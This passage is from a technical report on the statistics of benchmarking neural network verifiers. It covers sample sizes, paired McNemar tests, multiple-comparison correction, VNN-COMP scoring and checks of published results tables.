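The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 50%, so an author who doesn't know what to expect can use that value. For a 95% confidence interval with a half-width of 3 percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.25/0.0009, or about 1,067 instances. With a limit of 300 seconds per instance, verifying them one at a time could take up to 89 hours.

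If the claim is only about a test set of N images, the finite population correction reduces the number of instances to verify from n to n/(1 + (n − 1)/N). The table assumes a certified fraction of 50% (own calculation).

| Half-width | Instances, future inputs | Longest running time at 300 s each | Instances, test set of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 96 | 8 hours | 95 |
| 5 points | 384 | 32 hours | 370 |
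| 3 points | 1,067 | 89 hours | 964 |
| 2 points | 2,401 | 200 hours | 1,936 |
| 1 point | 9,604 | 800 hours | 4,899 |

The correction hardly matters until the half-width is 3 points or less. At 1 point it halves the work.

If the expected fraction is 80%, the number of instances needed for a 3-point margin falls to 683. At 95% the formula gives 203, but that is too few, because the Wilson interval for a sample of that size extends about 4 points below the observed fraction.

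### Sample size for a comparison

To compare two verifiers, an author has to choose the smallest lead worth detecting and the power, which is the probability that the test will be significant if the lead really is that large. A power of 80% is common.

Only discordant pairs count in McNemar's test, so let ψ be their share of the population and δ the stronger verifier's true lead. The stronger verifier then wins a share θ of the discordant pairs:

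θ = ½ + δ/(2ψ)

If the verifiers were equally strong, the observed share among m discordant pairs would have a standard error of 0.5/√m. Significance at the 5% level therefore requires an observed share of at least ½ + 0.98/√m. When the true share is θ, the standard error is √(θ(1 − θ)/m), and the observed share is above θ − 0.84 standard errors in 80% of experiments. The power is 80% when those two values meet:

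½ + 0.98/√m = θ − 0.84 × √(θ(1 − θ)/m)

Solving for m and dividing by ψ gives the number of instances:

m = [(0.98 + 0.84 × √(θ(1 − θ)))/(θ − ½)]² and n = m/ψ

Suppose 10% of instances are discordant and the true lead is 5 points. The stronger verifier then wins θ = 75% of the disagreements, so the experiment needs m = (1.344/0.25)² = 28.9 discordant instances, or roughly n = 290 instances in total. For a lead of 2 points, θ is 60%, m is 194 and n is roughly 1,900. If both verifiers used the full 300-second limit on every instance, the first experiment would take 48 hours and the second more than 300 hours.

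These numbers apply to the asymptotic and mid-p tests. The exact test needs about 2/δ more instances, or 40 more for the 5-point lead and 100 more for the 2-point lead.

| True lead | 5% discordant | 10% discordant | 20% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 390 | 850 | 1,700 |
| 2 points | 930 | 1,900 | 3,900 |
| 1 point | 3,900 | 7,800 | 16,000 |

Two versions of the same verifier usually disagree on fewer instances than two unrelated tools do, so a small improvement to an existing verifier is easier to detect than an equally small difference between unrelated tools (own calculation). The result files of earlier competitions are a good source for a first estimate of ψ.

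On 200 instances with 10% discordant, a true lead of 2 percentage points would reach significance in only about one experiment in seven. With 20 discordant pairs, significance requires a split of at least 15 to 5, which is a lead of 5 points, so every significant result in favour of the stronger verifier would show at least two and a half times its true lead.

### Saving the long runs for the hard images

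A random sample of a test set contains many images that a fast method could settle in under a second. It is more efficient to run fast bounds and an attack on the whole test set first, then run the full verifier only on a random sample of the images that remain unresolved.

Suppose that the fast methods prove 40% of 10,000 test images and falsify 35%, counting misclassified images as falsified. This leaves 2,500 images unresolved. The author draws 200 of them at random, and the full verifier proves 100. The certified fraction for the whole test set is estimated as

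0.40 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 52.5%

Only the second part comes from a sample, so the standard error is 0.25 × √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or about 0.9 points. Drawing 200 images at random from the whole test set would give a standard error of 3.5 points. The Wilson interval for 100 of 200 is 43.1% to 56.9%, which gives 50.8% to 54.2% for the whole test set.

That comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the two-stage design, because 200 unresolved images take much longer to verify than 200 ordinary ones. A random sample would need 800 images to include as many hard ones, and its standard error would be 1.8 points. So for the same number of long runs, the two-stage design halves the standard error. It also requires a fast pass over the other 9,200 images, which takes 1.3 hours at half a second each.

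The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The fast proofs are sound and the counterexamples are genuine. An error here affects thousands of images.
- The full verifier can prove everything that the fast method proves. Otherwise the 52.5% describes the two methods used together.
- The author draws the second sample at random from all unresolved images, without skipping those that run out of memory.
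- The claim is about these 10,000 images. For future inputs, the standard error rises to about 1.0 point.

The second stage can also tighten the upper bound, which is 65% after the fast attack. If the full verifier finds counterexamples for 40 of the 200 sampled images, the estimated upper bound falls to 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 60%.

The method saves less in a comparison of two verifiers. If both verifiers can settle the easy images, all discordant pairs are among the unresolved ones. If 10% of all images give discordant pairs and a quarter are unresolved, then 40% of the unresolved images give discordant pairs. The 194 discordant pairs needed for a 2-point lead therefore require about 485 unresolved images. A random sample of 1,900 images would contain about as many unresolved ones, so the method saves only the time spent on easy images, which may be small.

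### More instances or more time for each

A fixed compute budget can cover many instances with a short time limit or fewer instances with a long one. These choices estimate different quantities, because a verifier proves fewer instances robust in 30 seconds than in 300. They can still be compared by the range each gives for the network's true robust share. This range accounts for both sampling error and instances the verifier leaves unresolved.

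Suppose a verifier proves 45% of instances within 30 seconds and 55% within 300 seconds, and an attack falsifies 30% within a few seconds. If the budget has to cover the worst case, in which every instance uses its full time limit, the ranges are as follows (own calculation, with Wald margins).

| Budget | Instances and limit | Range for the true robust share | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 720 at 30 s | 41.4% to 73.3% | 32 points |
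| 6 hours | 72 at 300 s | 43.5% to 80.6% | 37 points |
| 60 hours | 7,200 at 30 s | 43.9% to 71.1% | 27 points |
| 60 hours | 720 at 300 s | 51.4% to 73.3% | 22 points |

With six hours, sampling error is the larger problem, so the short limit gives the narrower range. The long limit is better with 60 hours because unknown results then widen the range more than sampling error does.

A short time limit is riskier when the aim is to rank verifiers. BICCOS can spend 10 seconds or more preparing its cutting planes, which is at least a third of a 30-second limit but a small part of a 300-second one. A lead at 30 seconds is therefore weak evidence about which verifier would lead at 300 seconds.

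Another way to save time is to stop runs that will probably time out. Kaulen, König and Hoos pause the verifier at regular intervals and use a trained classifier to predict whether it will finish in the remaining time. The classifier's inputs include the current bounds, the number of branches and the share of branches already proved. If the predicted probability of a timeout exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 99%, they stop the run and count the result as unknown. Across their benchmarks, this cut total running time by 64% on average and solved a comparable number of instances. An author could therefore run 2.8 times as many instances in the original time, which would reduce the standard error by 40%.

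The classifier must be trained on full-length runs of the same verifier, so the method saves time overall only in large studies. Wrong predictions also leave some instances as unknown that the verifier would have proved. If this happens more often for one verifier than for another, it distorts the comparison, so the author should run a random subset to the full time limit and count the lost proofs.

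### Measuring the largest safe ε for each input

All of these calculations fix ε in advance, and the value chosen can affect which network looks more robust. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, by Bosman, Berger and colleagues, compares two MNIST networks. At ε = 0.012, the first is robust on 100% of the correctly classified training images and the second on 93%. At ε = 0.04, the figures are 49% and 66%.

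One approach avoids choosing a single ε by estimating each input's critical ε, the largest ε at which the network is still robust on that input. The values for many inputs form a robustness distribution, which shows the fraction of inputs certified at any ε. Each critical ε is found by a binary search over 200 values between 0.001 and 0.399. A proof of robustness at one value also holds at all smaller values, and a counterexample at one value also applies at all larger ones.

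The study tested 12 fully connected MNIST networks on the first 100 training and first 100 test images, excluding misclassified ones. Each query was limited to one CPU-hour. On the training images, an ordinary binary search took an average of 12.7 queries and 2.8 CPU-hours per image. At that rate, 200 images would take about 565 CPU-hours for a single network. Running two queries at once raised the average CPU time per image to 3.5 hours but cut the waiting time from 2.7 hours to 1.9.

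Fewer images would be needed if the critical ε values followed a known distribution. For 11 of the 12 networks, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test did not reject a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a normal curve. This is weak evidence for a log-normal distribution because, with 100 images, the test rejects only if the observed and assumed cumulative curves differ by about 14 percentage points or more at some ε. The assumed distribution could therefore still be quite inaccurate for the lowest 5% of values.

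The approach is also difficult to use on harder networks. For a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, 30% to 62% of the test images were unsolved (no query on them succeeded), depending on how the network was trained. Leaving those images out is as misleading as removing unknowns from a certified fraction. The cautious choice is to give them a critical ε of zero, but then the lower limit for the least robust 5% of images is also zero.

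### Confidence bounds on a quantile

In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues summarise the distribution with one low quantile. Their robustness margin at σ = 5% is the value of ε at which the network is robust on 95% of the inputs it classifies correctly.

They give two confidence intervals for it. One makes no assumption about the distribution's shape. The author sorts the n critical ε values from smallest to largest and takes the values in positions l and u as the limits. The number of values below the true 5% quantile follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability 0.05, which determines the positions:

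l = (2.5% point of that binomial distribution) + 1

u = (97.5% point of that binomial distribution) + 1

The limits are the 2nd and 11th smallest values for 100 inputs, and the 5th and 17th for 200 (own calculation). The other interval assumes a log-normal distribution, and its limits come from the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms.

To test the intervals, Kielhöfer and colleagues took critical ε values for about 1,000 images on each of three MNIST networks. They drew samples of 10 to 850 values, 1,000 times for each size, and counted how often the intervals of two networks did not overlap and so identified the more robust one. The distribution-free interval needed at least 200 inputs to do this reliably, and the log-normal interval needed about 100.

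With fewer than 20 inputs, the distribution-free interval often favoured one of two equally robust networks. This happens because all the sampled values can lie above the true 5% quantile, which makes the whole interval too high. With 20 inputs, the probability of this is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. It falls below 2.5% only with 72 or more inputs, so smaller samples cannot give a two-sided 95% interval of this kind (own calculation).

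The log-normal interval needs fewer inputs because it assumes the shape of the distribution. An earlier thesis, *Robustness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Kielhöfer, 2024), tried a Bayesian version that stopped after about 30 images. Its results agreed with the distribution-free interval from about 1,000 images only about 80% of the time, and Kielhöfer concluded that the log-normal assumption was too strong. The later method is different and did better, but both studies used only three networks, all trained on MNIST, so the distribution-free interval is safer for other data.

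If the application already fixes ε, searching for critical values is unnecessary. The robustness margin is at least ε if the network is robust at ε on at least 95% of inputs. If a verifier proves robustness at ε for 59 out of 59 random, correctly classified inputs, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit for the share of robust inputs is 0.05^(1/59), or 95.05%. This takes 59 queries, compared with about 750 for a binary search on the same inputs.

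### Stopping when the result turns significant

Verifying 100 instances, testing the difference, and adding another 100 if the p-value is 0.08 raises the chance of a false positive. Kielhöfer and colleagues recommend a similar procedure for networks, collecting critical ε values until the two confidence intervals no longer overlap, and do not correct for the repeated comparisons. Requiring separate intervals is stricter than a test at the 5% level, which partly offsets the problem, but the chance of a false positive still grows with each comparison.

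Testing after every instance and stopping at the first significant result increases the false-positive rate. In the asymptotic McNemar test, a 4 to 0 split is already significant at the 5% level, and two equally strong verifiers have a 12.5% chance (2/16) of splitting their first four disagreements 4 to 0 or 0 to 4. A 7 to 1 split in either direction is also significant, and another 3.1% of experiments reach one without an earlier significant result. About 16% of experiments therefore stop with a false result within ten disagreements. The exact test produces fewer false results, but its false-positive rate still exceeds 5% by the ninth disagreement.

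Looking at the results less often lowers the false-alarm rate, but even two looks raise it above 5%. In large samples with equally spaced looks, each tested at the 5% level, the rate is about 8% for two looks, 14% for five and 19% for ten. It approaches 100% as the number of looks grows without limit.

Repeated testing is more defensible when the only aim is to pick a network. König adapted F-Race, which verifies all candidate networks on one input at a time. After each input, it runs a significance test at the 5% level and drops the networks that are clearly behind. When two networks remain, it uses McNemar's test without a continuity correction. A simpler version drops every network that is not in the lead and starts with the inputs on which the network's two highest scores are closest, because those are most likely to have counterexamples. König, Hoos and van Rijn (2024) report in *Accelerating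 Adversarially Robust Model Selection for Deep Neural Networks via Racing* that this version was 108 times as fast as full verification for 31 MNIST networks and 42 times as fast for 27 CIFAR-10 networks.

If two candidates are about equally good, dropping the better one does little harm. But the results when verification stops are poor estimates of robustness, since the inputs were chosen for their difficulty. An author who wants to publish the winner's certified fraction should measure it on a new random sample.

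The simplest way to protect a claim that one verifier is better is to fix the number of instances before the first run. An author who wants the option of stopping early can test the results at five planned points and claim a difference at any of them only if p ≤ 0.01, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

A third option is to fix the number of discordant pairs instead of the number of instances. If the verifiers are equally strong, each discordant pair is a fair coin toss however many instances it took to find, so the exact test remains valid. This also removes the need to guess ψ. With 33 discordant pairs, for example, a split of 23 to 10 or wider is significant. If the stronger verifier wins three quarters of all disagreements, the experiment has an 82% chance of detecting the difference (own calculation). The author should also set a maximum number of instances, because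 two very similar verifiers might take thousands to produce 33 disagreements. If the experiment reaches that maximum first, the author can run the exact test once on the pairs found so far.

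## Judging and reporting comparisons across many verifiers and benchmarks

A test at the 5% level limits the false-alarm rate to 5% for one comparison, but a results table usually contains many. Six verifiers form 15 pairs. If all six are equally strong and an author tests every pair on one large benchmark, the chance of at least one significant result is about 37% (own calculation). This is lower than the 54% for 15 independent tests because each verifier appears in five pairs, so one verifier's lucky result affects all five tests.

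### The Holm correction

The Holm correction keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole set at or below 5%. For M comparisons, the author should:

1. compute the M p-values and sort them from smallest to largest;
2. compare the smallest with 0.05/M, the next with 0.05/(M − 1), and so on up to 0.05 for the largest;
3. stop at the first p-value above its threshold, and call only the comparisons before it significant.

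This works even if the tests depend on one another. Suppose k of the M pairs are truly equal. The procedure can pass at most M − k other pairs before it reaches the first of these, so the threshold at that point is at most 0.05/k. The chance that any of the k equal pairs has a p-value below 0.05/k is at most k × 0.05/k, or 5%.

In the 2025 malware benchmark MalBeWare, which six verifiers entered, the totals almost determine the splits. In Kaulen and colleagues' published results, α,β-CROWN proved 131 properties and refuted the other 19. No verifier received a penalty, so all the other verifiers' proofs are among those 131. NeuralSAT missed 4 of them, nnenum 6, PyRAT 10, CORA 43 and NNV 82. α,β-CROWN therefore leads NeuralSAT 4 to 0, nnenum 6 to 0, and so on. The split between any two other verifiers depends on how many misses they share. NeuralSAT leads PyRAT 6 to 0 if PyRAT missed everything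 that NeuralSAT missed, and 10 to 4 if they shared no misses (own calculation).

| Pair | Possible splits | Exact p | Holm threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine pairs that include CORA or NNV | 33 to 0 or stronger evidence, except CORA against NNV and some overlaps | below 0.001 | 0.0033 to 0.0071 | yes |
| α,β-CROWN and PyRAT | 10 to 0 | 0.002 | 0.0083 | yes |
| α,β-CROWN and nnenum | 6 to 0 | 0.031 | 0.010 | no |
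| NeuralSAT and PyRAT | 6 to 0, up to 10 to 4 | 0.031 to 0.18 | not reached | no |
| α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT | 4 to 0 | 0.125 | not reached | no |
| nnenum and PyRAT | 4 to 0, up to 10 to 6 | 0.125 to 0.45 | not reached | no |
| NeuralSAT and nnenum | 2 to 0, up to 6 to 4 | 0.50 to 0.75 | not reached | no |

Ten of the 15 pairs differ significantly. Without the correction, α,β-CROWN's lead over nnenum would have counted as well.

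The author has to choose the set of comparisons before seeing the results. An author who only wants to compare α,β-CROWN with each rival runs five tests, and the lead over nnenum is then significant only if its p-value is at most 0.025. The exact p-value is still above this threshold, but the mid-p value of 0.016 is below it.

With no reversals, a lead of L instances has an exact p-value of 2^(1−L), so doubling the number of comparisons raises the lead required after correction by only about one instance. The required lead is 6 for one comparison, 8 for five and 10 for 15. For 180 comparisons, such as 15 pairs of verifiers on each of 12 benchmarks, it is 13.

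### Why the winner's margin is too large

A verifier ranks first in a table partly because it is strong and partly because the instances suited it. Suppose that six equally strong verifiers run on 200 instances and that any two of them disagree on 10% of the instances. By chance alone, the winner finishes on average 4 instances (2 percentage points) above the mean of the six, 2 instances (1 point) ahead of the runner-up and 8 instances (4 points) ahead of the last (own calculation).

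Reporting only the best row has a similar effect. If a new method has a true lead of 2 points on each of 12 networks, with the same sample size and disagreement rate, the largest of the 12 observed leads averages 5.6 points. An abstract that quotes only this lead would report nearly three times the true gain. Le and Cao's survey lists each paper's largest gain, so some of those gains are probably too high for this reason.

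An author can avoid the problem by reporting the average lead across all the networks alongside the largest lead. To measure the winner's lead fairly, the author can pick the winner on half of the instances and measure its lead on the other half.

### What one instance is worth in a total score

VNN-COMP adds up scores from benchmarks of very different sizes. A correct answer earns 10 points, and each benchmark's points are scaled so that the best tool scores 100. One more solved instance therefore adds 1,000 divided by the best tool's points to the benchmark score. A wrong answer subtracts 15 times as much, although a benchmark score cannot fall below zero. The table uses the strict rule for accepting counterexamples (own calculation).

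| Benchmark | Instances | Best tool's points | Value of one solved instance | Cost of one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve | 12 | 120 | 8.3 | up to 91.7 |
| VGGNet16 (extended track) | 18 | 180 | 5.6 | 83 |
| cGAN | 21 | 210 | 4.8 | 71 |
| SoundnessBench | 50 | 500 | 2.0 | 30 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 1,750 | 0.57 | 8.6 |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 10,800 | 0.09 | 1.4 |

The description of the cersyve benchmark lists nine control tasks with two networks each, which suggests 18 instances, but the published results add up to 12. Each of these counts as much as 90 safeNLP instances. CORA solved 11 of the 12 and gave one wrong answer. It earned 110 points for the correct answers and lost 150 for the wrong one, so its score was 0 instead of 91.7. On safeNLP, one wrong answer lowered its score by 1.4 points.

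Small benchmarks can decide places in the ranking. NNV finished fifth, 56 points ahead of nnenum, although nnenum solved 1,596 instances and NNV solved 1,101. nnenum did not enter the cersyve benchmark, where solving seven instances would have put it ahead of NNV. On safeNLP, nnenum would have needed to solve more than 600 additional instances to make up the 56 points, but it had only 104 left to solve.

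The organisers deliberately weight all benchmarks equally. If they counted solved instances instead, safeNLP would have 40% of the weight in the regular track, and one kind of small text classifier would dominate the ranking. Either choice is defensible, but a ranking that changes with the weights is weak evidence about which verifier is stronger.

### How certain is a rank?

A pairwise test doesn't show how much a ranking based on a total score could change. The bootstrap can estimate this from a table that has one row per instance and one column per verifier:

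1. In each benchmark with n instances, draw n rows at random with replacement. Keep each row whole, so that all verifiers face the same instances.
2. Recompute every verifier's points, the best tool's points, the benchmark scores and the totals.
3. Rank the verifiers by total score.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times, and report how often each verifier takes each place.

If a benchmark tests the same image several times, the author should draw whole images with all their rows.

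The percentage of resamples in which a verifier leads is not the probability that it is the stronger one. Even if two verifiers are equally strong, whichever happens to lead in the data will also lead in most resamples. In the earlier example, where BICCOS alone proved 10 of 200 instances and GCP-CROWN alone proved 4, BICCOS leads in about 93% of resamples, but the exact p-value is 0.18.

Resampling instances within each benchmark tests whether the ranking would hold for other instances of the same kinds. Resampling whole benchmarks with replacement tests whether it would hold for another set of benchmarks proposed and selected in the same way, and requires only the published benchmark scores.

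In 2025, first-placed α,β-CROWN scored higher than second-placed NeuralSAT on eight of the 16 regular benchmarks and equalled it on the other eight, so NeuralSAT cannot lead in any resample. Fifth place is less certain. NNV's lead of 56 points over nnenum has a standard deviation of 171 points across resamples, and nnenum would finish ahead in about 37% of them (own calculation). These figures are rough because there are only 16 benchmarks.

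### A tie that hides a difference

Totals can also hide which problems each verifier solved. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents VeriStable, an extension of NeuralSAT. During the search, VeriStable looks for ReLU units whose input can no longer change sign. These units behave linearly, so the verifier doesn't need to split them.

On MNISTFC, a benchmark of three digit classifiers, VeriStable and α,β-CROWN each solved 78 instances.

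| Verifier | Verified | Falsified | Solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriStable | 55 | 23 | 78 | 573 |
| α,β-CROWN | 56 | 22 | 78 | 582 |

The scores differ because this comparison gave 10 points for a proof and 1 for a counterexample. With 10 points for either, as in the 2025 competition, both verifiers would have scored 780. On this benchmark, 56 properties are known to hold and 23 to fail. α,β-CROWN therefore proved everything that VeriStable proved and one more property, while VeriStable found one more counterexample. Neither difference is evidence that one verifier is stronger on other instances, but someone who needs proofs would rank the two differently on this benchmark from someone who needs counterexamples.

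The overall result should also be broken down by benchmark. Across all six benchmarks, VeriStable verified 440 instances and α,β-CROWN verified 432. On the five benchmarks taken from the 2022 competition, each verified 392. VeriStable's entire lead in verified instances comes from the sixth, MNIST_GDVB, where it verified 48 and α,β-CROWN verified 40.

Duong and colleagues built that benchmark by generating 608 instances and removing every one that α,β-CROWN or another rival, MN-BaB, solved within 200 seconds. They reasonably wanted harder problems, but the filter also removed instances that α,β-CROWN solved quickly and VeriStable could not solve, while keeping instances that VeriStable solved quickly and neither rival could. A lead for VeriStable on the remaining instances is therefore a biased estimate of its lead on all 608. The filter could have avoided this bias by also removing instances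 that VeriStable solved within 200 seconds.

They also left out 133 of the 713 instances because no verifier had solved them, which raises every certified fraction but does not affect a paired test.

### What recent papers report

Four publications from 2025 and 2026 give an impression of current practice. They came from searches for the wording of the NeurIPS checklist and for recent results tables, so they are not a representative sample.

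- Chiu and colleagues report no error bars, like Zhou and colleagues before them.
- *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), which presents another extension of α,β-CROWN, gives the verified percentage, average time and attack upper bound for up to six methods on 12 networks and benchmarks. Its main results table allows 148 pairwise comparisons (own calculation) and contains no intervals or tests.
- Kaulen and colleagues print counts of verified, falsified and penalised instances without intervals. They also publish every tool's result files and the scoring scripts, so a reader can calculate whatever is missing.
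- *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* separates correct from incorrect answers and divides the undecided instances by cause.

That last breakdown is useful because "unknown" can mean several things. Of 912 instances, the software verifier 2LS timed out on 4 and returned "unknown" on 894, so a longer time limit would hardly help it. CPAchecker timed out on 292 and ran out of memory on 265. These labels are not consistent across verifiers, however, because CBMC reports timeouts as errors.

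The NeurIPS guidelines, as reprinted by Zhou and colleagues, let an author answer "Yes" if the paper gives error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for the experiments behind its main claims. They also warn against symmetric error bars that extend into impossible values, a problem with Wald intervals near 0% and 100%. An author could meet the requirement with Wilson intervals and one paired test of the main comparison.

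### What to publish

The following information lets readers check a comparison and reuse its results:

- Outcomes per instance: one row for each instance and verifier, with the network, property, outcome and running time. For unknowns, add the cause, such as a timeout or lack of memory.
- Selection rule: the population, the method of drawing instances, and the number of instances that each filter removed.
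- Denominator: the number of instances counted, and what happened to misclassified inputs and unknowns.
- Seeds: those used for drawing instances, for attacks and for the search. A claim about a training method also needs the training seeds.
- Repeats: the number of runs, and the number of instances whose outcome changed.
- Hardware: the processor, GPU, numerical precision, software versions and time limit. Mark any figures copied from other publications.
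- Intervals: one for each certified fraction, and one for each lead that supports a main claim.
- Discordant counts: for each pair of verifiers, the number of instances that only one of them proved, in each direction.

Six verifiers need only 15 pairs of discordant counts per benchmark, which fit in a small appendix table.

### Checking a table that gives only totals

Readers can still learn a lot from a table that doesn't give results for each instance. The checks below use the results of *Clip-and-Verify*. When a bound proves only part of a region, the method cuts off that part and continues with the rest. The checks compare BICCOS with clipping to BICCOS alone on the 11 of 12 networks and benchmarks where both have results. All the counts, leads and p-values were calculated for this report from the published figures.

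1. Turn percentages into counts, and see whether the tables agree. Most of the percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests 200 instances. They match the separate table of counts with one exception. On the benchmark cifar10-resnet, which has 72 instances, β-CROWN with clipping verified 63 in one table and 86.11%, or 62, in the other.

2. Compare each certified fraction with the attack upper bound. None exceeds it, so this check reveals no false proofs.

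3. Set aside figures from other experiments. The β-CROWN and BICCOS results in the table of counts come from the same hardware as the new method. The other tools' results come from the competition reports of 2021, 2022 and 2024.

4. Look up the baseline in its original paper. BICCOS verified 121 CIFAR-100 instances in this comparison but 125 in the one by Zhou and colleagues. On the network CNN-B-Adv, it verified 102 images here and 109 there, while BICCOS with clipping verified 103. The older result for the baseline is thus better than the new result for the improved method. Different hardware, settings or software versions could explain this, and a reader should be wary of any lead smaller than such a gap.

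5. Write the leads as numbers of instances. Clipping made no difference on four networks and gained one or two instances on five others. It gained 6 on TinyImageNet and 10 on CIFAR-100. Only these two leads could be significant in the exact test.

6. Use the upper bound to limit the reversals. On TinyImageNet, BICCOS alone can have proved at most 157 − 144 = 13 instances that the version with clipping missed. The exact p-value is therefore between 0.031 and 0.38. On CIFAR-100, the limit is 37 reversals, and the p-value is between 0.002 and 0.33.

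7. Correct for the number of rows. With 11 tests, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.0045. The CIFAR-100 lead meets this condition only if there was no reversal at all, and the TinyImageNet lead cannot meet it.

8. Test the pooled lead if the claim is about the whole table. Clipping gained 23 proofs over 1,902 instances, or 1.2 percentage points. This lead is significant with up to about 50 reversals out of a possible 111, provided that the instances are independent. They may not be, because several of the CIFAR networks could share test images.

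9. Find out where the authors tuned the method. They compared rules for choosing which ReLU units to refine on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the two benchmarks with the largest gains. The leads there may therefore be larger than they would be on new images.

10. Look for running times on individual instances. On one ACAS Xu instance, α,β-CROWN without clipping timed out, while the versions with clipping finished in 7 to 9 seconds. With a limit of about two minutes, small fluctuations in speed are very unlikely to explain that difference.
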